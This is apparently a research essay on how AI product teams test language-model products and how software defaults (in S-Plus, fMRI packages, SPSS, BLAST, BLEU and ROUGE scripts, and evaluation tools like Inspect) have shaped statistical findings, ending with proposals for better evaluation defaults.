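"Human checks" refers to two activities. Some teams have experts grade outputs during development, which is a form of testing. Others have someone approve each action before the agent carries it out, as when an engineer decides whether to follow an agent's advice about a failing server. Approval prevents harm, but it produces a failure rate only if the team counts the rejections.

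Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. An A/B test can be better evidence than a benchmark because it uses real requests. But the team has to group conversations by user, as Ren and Ahn did for their business-analysis agent, to avoid frequent false alarms.

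Teams gave practical reasons for not having a test set. In regulated fields there is no public data, and some teams took months to collect and label their own. One company customizes its voice agents for each client, so no single test set would fit them all. Mistakes by an agent that handles insurance may only show up later, as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

Some teams have a good way to combine automated judges with human experts. The judge gives each output a confidence score, and experts review the outputs with low scores plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample catches some of the failures the judge missed. The team can also use both groups of reviewed outputs to estimate without bias how often its product fails, provided it weights them correctly.

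For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, at organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts and 13 had tried automated tests, but only three actively used judge models.

Twelve began with informal checks that practitioners call "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product, reads the replies and forms an impression. Some of these checks are fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters, scored each reply out of ten in a spreadsheet, and compared the prompts at the end. This is an evaluation with items, a scorer and an average, and adding repetitions and a paired comparison would be easy.

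Judge models were much rarer in these interviews (3 of 19) than in the agent survey (16 of 31). Chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap, but the samples differ in several ways. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, a few months before the survey. Many survey respondents also came through events and courses about AI agents, where people are likely to know about newer methods.

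Large companies with more resources have similar problems. Van der Maden and colleagues summarize a study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. Many teams had no effective way, beyond basic health checks, to evaluate products whose output varies.

### What teams do with a score

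A content-moderation team in the interviews chose the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging with the share of posts deserving flagging that were caught. A team member called it "the easiest way to have one number". The team considered reporting the two shares separately but wanted something colleagues could follow even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. An interval would have been one more thing to explain, so a team with this goal may well leave it out even if its tool prints one.

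Many scores don't lead to any decision. A researcher at a software company described measuring groundedness, which is whether the documents a chatbot retrieves support its answers. The team had picked this metric because colleagues objected to it least. When the researcher asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer was that the team would "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

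van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of the 19 practitioners had experienced it. A designer of municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't help if the team doesn't know what caused it. The fault could lie in the prompt, the model, the document search or a combination of them. Another team heard from a tester that its chatbot sounded patronizing. The team accepted this but still had to work out whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its replies. When bad results arrive late in development, according to a data scientist at a large company, the team may release the product anyway and never fix the known problems.

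None of these teams had a plan for what to do at any score, so an error bar would not have helped them. Statistical precision becomes useful once a team has a rule, such as blocking a release when the failure rate passes 5%.

To find causes, van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and keep or undo the change. This is sensible, but small changes tend to have small effects, and a team that tested each edit with a single run would record many improvements and setbacks that were only noise. The advice works much better with several runs per question and a paired comparison.

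The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often responded to unreliability by limiting what the product can do. Some agents can only read data and write a report for an engineer. Others work in an isolated copy of the system until their changes pass fixed checks. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These limits reduce the need for a precise failure rate because failures do less harm. One team runs old models alongside new ones because its prompts and tests depend on how a particular model behaves and can break after an upgrade.

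### Are informal checks a mistake?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks may be "necessary adaptations" to the way language models work, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic rather than replace them. Earlier studies, by contrast, treated the reliance on manual checks as a weakness that better metrics would fix.

Their argument rests on four features of these products:

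- Teams build on general-purpose models that they can't retrain, so a good score on a public benchmark says little about their own use.
- Outputs vary, and users legitimately disagree about which ones are good, so there is often no reference answer to score against.
- A low score doesn't show which component to fix, while a person who reads the reply may see what went wrong.
- New evaluation tools take time to learn, and for some teams the benefit doesn't justify it.

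This argument is convincing when the goal is to find problems or decide what to measure. No metric would have shown that the chatbot sounded patronizing unless someone had first thought to test for it. Interviews, observation and expert review are also established research methods, and several practitioners were too quick to dismiss their own work as unscientific.

The argument is much weaker for estimating how often something happens. If 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a serious error, a person who reads 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing none. Informal checks are also a poor way to choose between two similar versions, especially if the person checking knows which version is new and hopes it is better. A team can avoid both problems while still relying on human judgment by having people grade a larger random sample without knowing which version produced each reply.

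The interviews can't show whether informal checks lead to better products than formal ones, because nobody compared the two. Van der Maden and colleagues also acknowledge that their background in design and human-computer interaction influenced how they interpreted the interviews.

### What the surveys don't ask

The surveys ask product teams who or what does the checking. None of these findings about product teams covers how many test items a team uses, how often it repeats them, whether it calculates a confidence interval, or whether users changed their tools' default settings. A team that answers "judge model" might run it once on 20 items or five times on 2,000.

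The samples are also far from random. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, events and an online course on AI agents, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and may have missed teams that have given up on formal evaluation. Both studies rely on self-reports collected in 2025.

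Surveys by companies that sell evaluation tools can be much larger but have a similar problem, since the companies' own customers are probably more likely to respond. For example, LangChain surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, but according to Pan and colleagues, the survey asked about motivations and challenges.

Published papers that report one run per item also rarely explain whether the researchers chose one run or never looked at the setting. Some teams may not have such a setting because they test in a spreadsheet. For the other teams, the companies that host evaluation platforms could probably find out without a survey, by counting how many of their users' experiments have a repetition count other than one.

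## Have software defaults changed findings in other fields?

Surveys of AI teams can't show whether teams run each item once because that is their tools' default, but other fields offer indirect evidence. Behavioral scientists have measured how strongly defaults influence people's choices, and researchers in several sciences have rerun analyses to see how much a software setting changed the results.

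### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons defaults affect what people choose. Changing a default takes effort. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may also treat it as what they already have, so any alternative feels like a departure from normal.

All three could apply to a developer whose evaluation tool runs each item once. The developer has to find the setting for the number of runs, may assume that the tool's makers consider one run enough, and will probably think of five runs as costing five times the normal price.

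Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in choices with opt-out ones, in which people get the option unless they refuse it. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, an average of 27 percentage points more people took the option when it was the default. Across all 58, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). Psychologists usually consider 0.5 a medium effect on this measure, called d, and 0.8 a large one.

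The effect of defaults varied a lot. It was significant in the expected direction in 46 datasets, not significant in 10, and significant in the opposite direction in 2. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other choices, and there were signs that they worked less well for environmental choices.

To find out why, two trained coders rated how much each study's design made the default look like a recommendation, look like the status quo, or take less effort to keep than to change. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but it may still matter, because few of the studies varied it much and the coders agreed only moderately when rating it. In real life, changing a default can take considerable effort. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box but later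 required a notarized statement.

### Does the effect survive the dispute over nudges?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Research on nudges has serious publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults alone had an average effect of 0.62 before that correction. They also found signs of publication bias but didn't adjust their main estimate for it.

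Two replies in the same journal adjusted for publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged over many statistical models of how the bias might work. The table shows its results for all nudges and for "structure" nudges, which include defaults as well as changes to the range of options or their consequences.

| Analysis | All nudges | Structure nudges |
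| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Corrected, all estimates | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Corrected, only the most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

The evidence favored an average effect of zero for nudges that provide information or reminders. Maier and colleagues called the evidence for structure nudges undecided and didn't report a separate result for defaults.

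In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08. They still named defaults as one of the few nudges that can be expected to have large and consistent effects. But they based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

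A better reason to treat defaults separately comes from trim and fill, one of the three corrections. It estimates which studies are missing and adds them back. This cut the average for all nudges to 0.08, but when Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to studies of defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish replications of an effect that everyone believes in. Such methods are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do, so the 0.80 deserves little weight, but the studies of defaults lacked the usual signs of publication bias.

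An average near zero also doesn't mean that every nudge fails. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022) point out that the nudge data include a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta because they received bigger portions, and another in which a restaurant menu listed vegetarian dishes separately. They argue that an average of such different things has no useful meaning. They also cite a study in which defaults strongly affected whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. That study is closer to an AI developer's situation than most of the research is, because the people choosing were trained professionals.

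Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that the corrected models still imply widely varying effects, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Among nudges with a true effect in the intended direction, the average would be 0.26 under one model and 0.44 under the other. These averages are weaker support for nudging than they seem, because averaging only the positive effects gives a positive number even if the average across all nudges is zero. A policymaker can't know in advance whether a new nudge will have a positive effect.

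Nudges also seem to have smaller effects outside academic studies. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, trials by two government nudge units changed behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. But the analysis behind these figures excluded changes to defaults, so it doesn't show whether their effects are also smaller outside academic studies.

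Defaults probably affect choices, often strongly, but the 27 points can't be applied to evaluation software. In most of the studies, people saw a choice and could accept or refuse it. Many users of an evaluation tool may never see the setting, which could make its default stronger. Experts with firm views about testing might ignore the default.

A default does no harm if a better setting would give the same answer, even if everyone keeps the default. The clearest way to check whether the setting affects the answer is to rerun an analysis on the same data and change only that setting.

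### A stopping rule in air-pollution research

In 2002, epidemiologists found that default settings in a statistics program had changed their estimates of how air pollution affects daily deaths. The National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study compared daily deaths with daily levels of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometers across, in the 90 largest US cities. The effect of one day's pollution on deaths is small and hard to separate from the effects of winter, heat and flu. Many researchers in the field used generalized additive models, which fit flexible curves for season and weather and estimate the effect of pollution alongside them. They often fitted these models with `gam`, a function in the statistics program S-Plus.

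The function refines its answer in rounds, each time estimating every component (season, temperature, pollution) in turn from the variation the others leave unexplained. By default, it stopped when a round changed its measures of fit by less than about 0.001, or after ten rounds.

This was adequate for many purposes, but not for estimating deaths from pollution. Pollution levels vary with season and weather, so the function needed many rounds to separate the deaths due to each, and each round changed the fit only slightly. It therefore stopped too early, while the estimate for pollution still included some deaths due to season or weather.

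Dominici, McDermott and colleagues measured the error with simulated data in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (2002). They generated 1,000 artificial records of daily deaths in Pittsburgh, in which deaths rose by 0.51% for every extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic meter of air. With the default settings, the average estimate was 36% too high, or 42% with a different type of curve. Stricter settings, which allowed up to 1,000 rounds and required a change below 10⁻¹⁵, reduced these errors to 7% and 18%.

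They then reanalyzed the real data from the 90 cities:

| Analysis | Rise in deaths per 10 µg/m³ of PM10 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gam`, default settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| `gam`, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Ordinary regression with preset types of curve | 0.21% | 0.06 |

Changing only the stopping rule reduced the estimated effect by a third. The standard error did not reflect this sensitivity. With the default settings, a 95% interval would run from about 0.31% to 0.51%, which excludes both later estimates.

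The choice of seasonal curve mattered too. When Dominici and colleagues let the curve in the ordinary regression bend less, the estimate rose from 0.21% to 0.31%. But researchers knew they had to choose a seasonal curve and could argue about it, whereas few had probably thought about the stopping rule. According to Dominici and colleagues, using the default settings was standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they began to investigate.

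All three analyses supported the main conclusion, giving strong evidence that deaths rise with particle pollution. But the size of the effect also mattered, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using such estimates to calculate the risk to the public, as Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) explain in *New Problems for an Old Design*.

The discovery delayed the EPA's review of its air-quality standard for particles. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, report that the agency identified nearly 40 published articles and asked their authors to redo the analyses by other methods. The Health Effects Institute, a research organization, appointed a panel to review the new results and published them as *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

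The makers of S-Plus tightened the default to 10⁻⁷ and 30 rounds. This was still looser than Dominici and colleagues recommended, although Samet and colleagues say that much stricter settings add little computing time. Some later researchers used stricter settings than the new default. For example, *Diurnal Temperature Range is a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease Death* used a newer version of S-Plus and reports following the stricter criteria.

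The `gam` function had a second fault that no setting could fix. When it calculated standard errors, it treated the curves for season and weather as straight lines, so it understated the uncertainty of each city's estimate. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie wrote a new function, `gam.exact`, to calculate them correctly. The combined estimate for all 90 cities was not affected because its standard error also included the variation between cities.

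### Cluster thresholds in brain imaging

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. If researchers tested each voxel at the 5% level, thousands would seem active by chance. Many researchers therefore choose a threshold for single voxels, then keep only clusters of neighboring voxels that pass it and are too large to be likely by chance. The software calculates the minimum cluster size that keeps the chance of even one false cluster in the whole brain at 5%.

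Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked this calculation with scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They drew groups at random and analyzed the scans as if the people had been doing a task. Since there was no task, every cluster the software found was a false positive. In about three million such analyses with the three most common software packages, the false positive rate was as high as 70% instead of the intended 5%.

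The main cause was the packages' assumption that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the packages calculate. One package, AFNI, also had a bug in its cluster calculation that went unnoticed for 15 years.

The error depended heavily on the threshold for single voxels. A looser threshold produces bigger clusters, where the wrong assumption matters more. The default threshold was p = 0.01 in the FSL package and p = 0.001 in SPM. False positives were far more common at 0.01. At 0.001 the rates were much closer to 5%, although often still above it. Both packages had the same fault, but researchers who kept FSL's default were more exposed to it than those who kept SPM's.

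"Cluster failure" first stated that its results called into question some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole literature on functional MRI. News reports widely repeated the number, but many of those studies hadn't used cluster inference. A later correction changed the figure to "a number of" studies. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had combined cluster inference with the looser threshold.

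Even the 3,500 papers are only at risk of having wrong findings, because a strong effect would also pass a correct test. Nobody can tell which results would fail one without reanalyzing them. It is also unclear how many of these researchers kept a default and how many chose 0.01 because it makes clusters easier to find. The experiment therefore shows that the setting greatly changes the false positive rate, but not how many published findings the default changed. The air-pollution case is stronger because researchers went back to the original data.

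The remedy was the stricter threshold or a permutation test, which shuffles the labels on the data many times to see how large the clusters get by chance. Permutation kept the false positive rate near 5% in most of the tests. It takes longer to run, which may be why the packages didn't originally use it for everything.

### Factor analysis in SPSS

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether the answers to many survey questions reflect a few underlying traits. SPSS, a statistics program popular in the social sciences, defaults to principal components, a related method that summarizes all the variation in the answers instead of only the variation that the questions share. By default, it also keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variation than a single question does.

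Both choices can mislead. Suppose five questions measure one trait, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Any two questions then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The trait explains 25% of the variation in the answers. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2

and accounts for 2/5, or 40%, of the variation. Each question's correlation with the component is √0.4, or about 0.63. A researcher who reads these numbers as describing the trait would think that the questions measure it better than they do. The gap shrinks as the number of questions grows.

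The eigenvalue rule tends to keep too many components. If 200 people answered 20 unrelated questions, the eigenvalues would average exactly 1, and about nine would exceed 1 by chance. The rule would keep those nine components when it should keep none. Parallel analysis, a better method, keeps only components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size. For a long time, researchers had to run extra code to use it in SPSS.

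*Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Costello and Osborne, 2005) describes a two-year search of the psychology literature that found more than 1,700 studies using some form of factor analysis. Well over half used principal components with varimax, a common way of rotating the results to make them easier to read. Most of those that reported how they chose the number of factors used the eigenvalue rule.

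This pattern matches the defaults, but it doesn't show that the defaults caused it. The eigenvalue rule was already popular before SPSS had menus, and textbooks and supervisors taught it. The software's makers may have adopted what researchers were already doing, and the default may then have kept the habit going. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar researchers who used programs with different defaults, or looking at what happened after a default changed. The survey also doesn't show how many of the studies would have reached a different conclusion with better settings.

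### A BLAST setting that users changed

BLAST is a program that biologists use to search databases for DNA or protein sequences similar to their own. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) maintains it. The `max_target_seqs` setting limits how many matches the program returns, with a default of 500. Many users wanted only the best match, so they set the limit to 1.

Shah, Nute and colleagues (2019), in *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows*, warned that BLAST doesn't reliably return the best match when users set this parameter. They argued that it returned the first match that passed its threshold, so the result could depend on the order of the sequences in the database. A biologist who used the top match to identify a microbe could get the wrong species.

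NCBI's Madden, Busby and Ye replied that the behavior in the example came from a bug, caused by a 2012 attempt to speed up DNA searches that went too far. The bug seemed to affect only alignments with an extremely large number of gaps, and they fixed it in version 2.8.1. In a separate reply, González-Pech, Stephens and Chan discussed other settings that users commonly misunderstand.

Even after the fix, a limit of one match can make BLAST miss the best match. The limit already affects the quick, rough comparison that BLAST runs before a careful one, so BLAST can discard a sequence that would have scored highest in the careful comparison. BLAST now warns users who ask for fewer than five matches.

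The default of 500 was the safer choice here, although people sometimes cite this case as an example of a harmful default. The trouble came from a setting with a misleading name. The argument was also about how the program behaves on particular searches, and it did not establish how many published findings were wrong.

### Translation scores that depended on the script

The closest precedent for AI evaluation comes from research on language technology. Since 2002, researchers have scored machine translation mostly with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The formula is

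BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a word, so scripts split text into tokens in different ways before counting. One script might treat "state-of-the-art" as a single token, while another splits it into seven, including the hyphens. If the phrase appears in both the translation and the reference, the first script counts one match and the second counts seven. Scripts also differed in whether they ignored capitalization and how they handled rare words.

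Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations under several common configurations and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Researchers often presented smaller gains as progress. The biggest problem was that they preprocessed the reference translations in their own ways, so two papers could use the same test set but effectively compare their systems with different references. Many papers didn't describe their preprocessing.

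Post responded with sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard test sets, takes ordinary text as input, and splits both the translation and the reference into tokens by its own fixed rules. It also prints a short signature recording its settings and version, which authors can copy into their papers. Researchers who accept the defaults therefore get comparable scores without first having to agree on settings.

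This case shows that preprocessing built into scripts changed reported results, since the translations stayed the same and only the scoring varied, but not how many published comparisons favored the wrong system. If a paper scored all its systems with one script, most of the effect would cancel out. The risk of a misleading comparison was greatest when researchers copied a competitor's score from another paper, as it is now when AI developers compare benchmark scores from different tools.

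### Summary scores with errors in them

ROUGE similarly scores a summary by how much it overlaps with one written by a person. Its inventor published it as a Perl script. Other developers then wrote Python versions that were easier to use but didn't always give the same scores. Even a correct version has several options, such as whether to reduce words to their stems so that "returns" matches "returned".

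*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than 2,000 papers that used the ROUGE metric. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Researchers often ran the metric in different ways, and the differences were large enough to affect comparisons. Grusky also tested the nonstandard ROUGE packages and concluded that thousands of papers had used packages with errors that produce incorrect scores.

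Some of these problems came from defaults and some from bugs. Leaving stemming off by default is legitimate, and it causes trouble only when someone compares the scores with those from a package that stems. Computing the overlap incorrectly is wrong under every setting. Readers of a paper usually can't tell whether a default or a bug affected its scores, because researchers rarely say which package they used. For the same reason, Grusky couldn't estimate how many published conclusions were wrong.

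A researcher choosing a package is unlikely to spot an error like this, because the scores look plausible and the same faulty code scores every system in the paper. The error becomes visible only when someone runs two packages on the same summaries.

### Comparable scores, fewer significance tests

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers published between 2010 and 2020. Nearly all used BLEU, and most used no other metric. Over the decade, researchers became less likely to test whether the difference between two systems was statistically significant and more likely to copy scores from earlier papers.

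A suitable test, a paired version of the bootstrap, had been available since 2004. It requires only the two systems' translations, so researchers could easily have run it on their own results, but not against a score they had copied, because they didn't have the other system's translations.

SacreBLEU made copied scores more comparable, but it didn't show whether a difference between them exceeded chance. Marie, Fujita and Rubino warned researchers not to treat it as a reason to copy scores without checking them. The tool probably didn't cause the decline in significance testing, since other things changed during the same years. For example, neural networks replaced older translation methods, and their early gains were often so large that a test may have seemed unnecessary.

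A field can standardize how it computes a score while paying less attention to the score's uncertainty, as happened with BLEU. SacreBLEU's developers added paired significance tests in version 2.0 (2021), but the program runs them only when the user asks.

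## Would better defaults make AI testing more rigorous?

Better defaults would probably make AI testing somewhat more rigorous, but no published study appears to have measured the effect. Research in other fields shows that people often keep defaults and that software settings can change results. It doesn't show that AI teams run each item once because that is the default in their tools, and there are at least four other possible explanations.

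### Five explanations for the same habits

| Main cause | What should follow |
| --- | --- |
| Defaults | Similar teams test differently if their tools have different defaults, and practice shifts soon after a default changes |
| Cost | Teams skip repeated runs but still report standard errors, which need no extra runs |
| Lack of statistical training | Teams ignore or misread error bars even when a tool prints them |
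| Incentives to report a clean number | Error bars are missing most often when the gap between systems is small, and become common once reviewers insist on them |
| Tools that copy their users | Practice changes first, and defaults follow |

Cost explains why testers don't repeat runs better than it explains why they leave out error bars. Artificial Analysis ran a 30-problem benchmark ten times and a 12,000-question one once, as a tester on a budget would. But testers can calculate a standard error from existing grades at no extra cost, and only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any measure of uncertainty to compare results.

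Some researchers in Cao and colleagues' survey knew that repetition was important and skipped it anyway, so lack of training is also only part of the explanation. Lack of training could still limit what a better default achieves. Arawjo cites earlier work showing that even researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars.

Chandrahas blames missing software, arguing that reviewers increasingly ask for error bars but authors had to program paired tests by hand, "so most did not". This explanation is plausible for paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons, but less convincing for a plain standard error, which LM Evaluation Harness prints every time.

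A study could compare papers that used LM Evaluation Harness or Inspect, which print standard errors, with papers that used tools that don't. This would be easy to do because the papers are public. But researchers who care about statistics may choose tools that print standard errors, so a difference between the two groups wouldn't prove that the default caused it.

A company that hosts an evaluation platform could test this better by giving half of its new accounts a default of one run and the other half a default of three, then counting how many users changed the setting. It could also check how many of the apparent improvements in each group held up in a larger test.

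Reporting practices can change quickly. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers research on models of networks, such as molecules or social connections. In 2017, 36.4% of papers in this field reported standard deviations for more than 30% of their results, and since 2022 about 80% have. The study doesn't identify a cause, so the rise could reflect software, reviewers, or researchers copying one another.

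### How the tools have changed

Tool developers have added better statistics, but mostly as options. By November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute offered clustered standard errors, Wilson intervals and Student-t intervals in Inspect. A t interval is the average plus or minus t standard errors, where t is larger for small tests (2.09 for 20 items, 1.98 for 100). When items are grouped, Inspect's Wilson interval uses an effective sample size, roughly the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

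A user who keeps the default settings still gets none of these. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than a hundred changes to Inspect in the ten releases between October 9 and 31. Most concern agents, the isolated environments they work in, and connections to model providers. None changed the default number of runs or added an interval to the standard scorers.

Phoenix supports repetition only in version 11.37.0 or later and only through the newer of two programming interfaces, according to an answer on Arize's community forum. Teams whose test scripts use the older interface have to rewrite part of them first. LangChain's *Repetitions to build confidence in your experiment results* announced repetition in LangSmith as a way to smooth out noise from both the product and the judge model, but LangSmith still defaults to one run.

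This pattern could arise because developers build what users ask for, and users probably ask for agent features more often than for intervals. It could also arise because developers don't want to surprise customers with a larger bill. It can't show what a different default would do, because these additions didn't change the defaults.

### Do checklists and guidance work better?

Conferences have tried asking researchers directly whether they report error bars. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 checklist asked only whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds, and the 2023 version expanded the question to include other information about statistical significance.

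The version that authors completed in 2026 came with detailed instructions, reproduced in *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient evaluation. Under these instructions, authors should state their assumptions and say whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. This information is useful because readers often confuse the two. Recht accepts that researchers should check whether a randomized method gives stable results, but criticizes the longer rules as "statistics creep".

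NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. If the main problem is an incentive to report a clean number, questions that carry so little penalty for answering "no" probably won't fix it.

The measured effects of checklists are mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked how often papers documented what others need to repeat the work, and compared the yearly growth in each kind of documentation before and after 2019. Growth was no more likely to speed up than to slow down (p = 0.84), and most of the improvement had begun before the checklist. The notable exception was hardware, where documentation grew faster after the checklist was introduced, particularly at NeurIPS.

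This is evidence against a large effect, but growth naturally slows as a practice becomes common, so a checklist could help without raising the yearly increase.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied a similar checklist for research on language processing. Reporting rates were higher than in a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, then barely changed for a year, with the average item differing by at most 2.2% between conferences. The later rates come from authors' own answers to the checklist, so part of the initial rise may come from authors overstating what they reported. Among reviewers, 17.0% found the checklist very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful.

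In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, use five runs per task and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix or work around than one that fails unpredictably, and that a single run can't show which kind an agent is.

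This argument is strong for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but weaker as a rule for every benchmark, because someone who only wants the average score on a large set of tasks may not care which ones fail.

NAAIMES, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, recommends running multiple trials per item, using a power analysis where possible to choose the number of items, and checking judge models against human grades. The network completed this guidance around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two questions remain open: whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

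NAAIMES also advises evaluators to use software such as Inspect, because homemade code is more likely to contain errors. An evaluator who follows that advice but overlooks the advice on repeated trials will get the default of one run per item. If the tool ran each item several times by default, evaluators would get repeated trials without having to read the guidance.

Software engineering researchers have written stricter rules. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify their number of repetitions, with a power analysis or by adding runs until the summary statistics stabilize. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) requires a confidence interval for every primary result, along with the exact model version and the date of the run. These rules and the 2026 guidance are too new for anyone to have measured much effect.

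### What a better default could look like

The examples below use the clothing shop's chatbot, at about 2 cents per graded reply and two minutes per human label.

| Design | Extra cost to the shop | What the team might see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interval next to every score | None | "80% (71% to 87%) for questions like these" |
| A paired result in the comparison view | None | "+4 points (−0.3 to +8.3)" |
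| A warning about small tests | None | "These versions differ on only 5 questions, too few for a significant result" |
| A small pilot with repeated runs | 150 replies, about $3 | "Five runs per question would narrow the interval by about 30%" |
| A prompt for human labels | 100 labels, over three hours | "Nobody has checked this judge against human grades" |

The first design is easy to build if the tool already calculates a standard error. For example, adding it to Inspect's list of past runs would require a wider column but no new statistical calculations.

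The paired result would probably be the most useful default for product teams, since most of them want to know whether a new version is better. The tool already has both versions' grades for every question. In Chandrahas's library, evalci, one command returns the gain, its interval and a p-value. For right-or-wrong grades, its permutation test gives essentially the same p-value as the coin-flip calculation in McNemar's test.

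A p-value alone would be a poor default because teams would treat 5% as a pass mark. The interval is more useful. If it runs from −0.3 to +8.3 points, the new version could be much better and is unlikely to be much worse, which may be all the shop needs to know before releasing it.

The warning about small tests needs no input from the user. If two versions differ on only five questions, even a 5 to 0 split would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so no result can reach the 5% level. With six differences, a 6 to 0 split can. For larger tests, the tool could use the sample-size formula to calculate the smallest gain it would detect 80% of the time. With 100 questions and 20% disagreement, this is about 13 points. A team hoping for a 3-point gain would then know it needs more questions or repeated runs.

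With a pilot, the tool would recommend a number of runs that suits the product instead of using one fixed number. It would run some of the questions two or three times and estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from run noise. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running a pilot on half of their LeetCode problems and checking its estimates on the other half. The estimates were rough. If unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14%, a typical pilot with an error at the high end of their range might give an estimate of 3% or 21%. A team could use such an estimate to decide whether repetition is worth considering, but not to choose between four runs and five.

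The prompt for human labels addresses the largest error in many product tests, but it also costs the most. When a judge model compares systems, Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for a public collection of Inspect tests, recommends starting with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge. The collection includes a program that learns how the judge's scores relate to those labels using isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. The program reports intervals that include the uncertainty from the labels. Users have to install an optional package to run it, so most of them probably won't use it.

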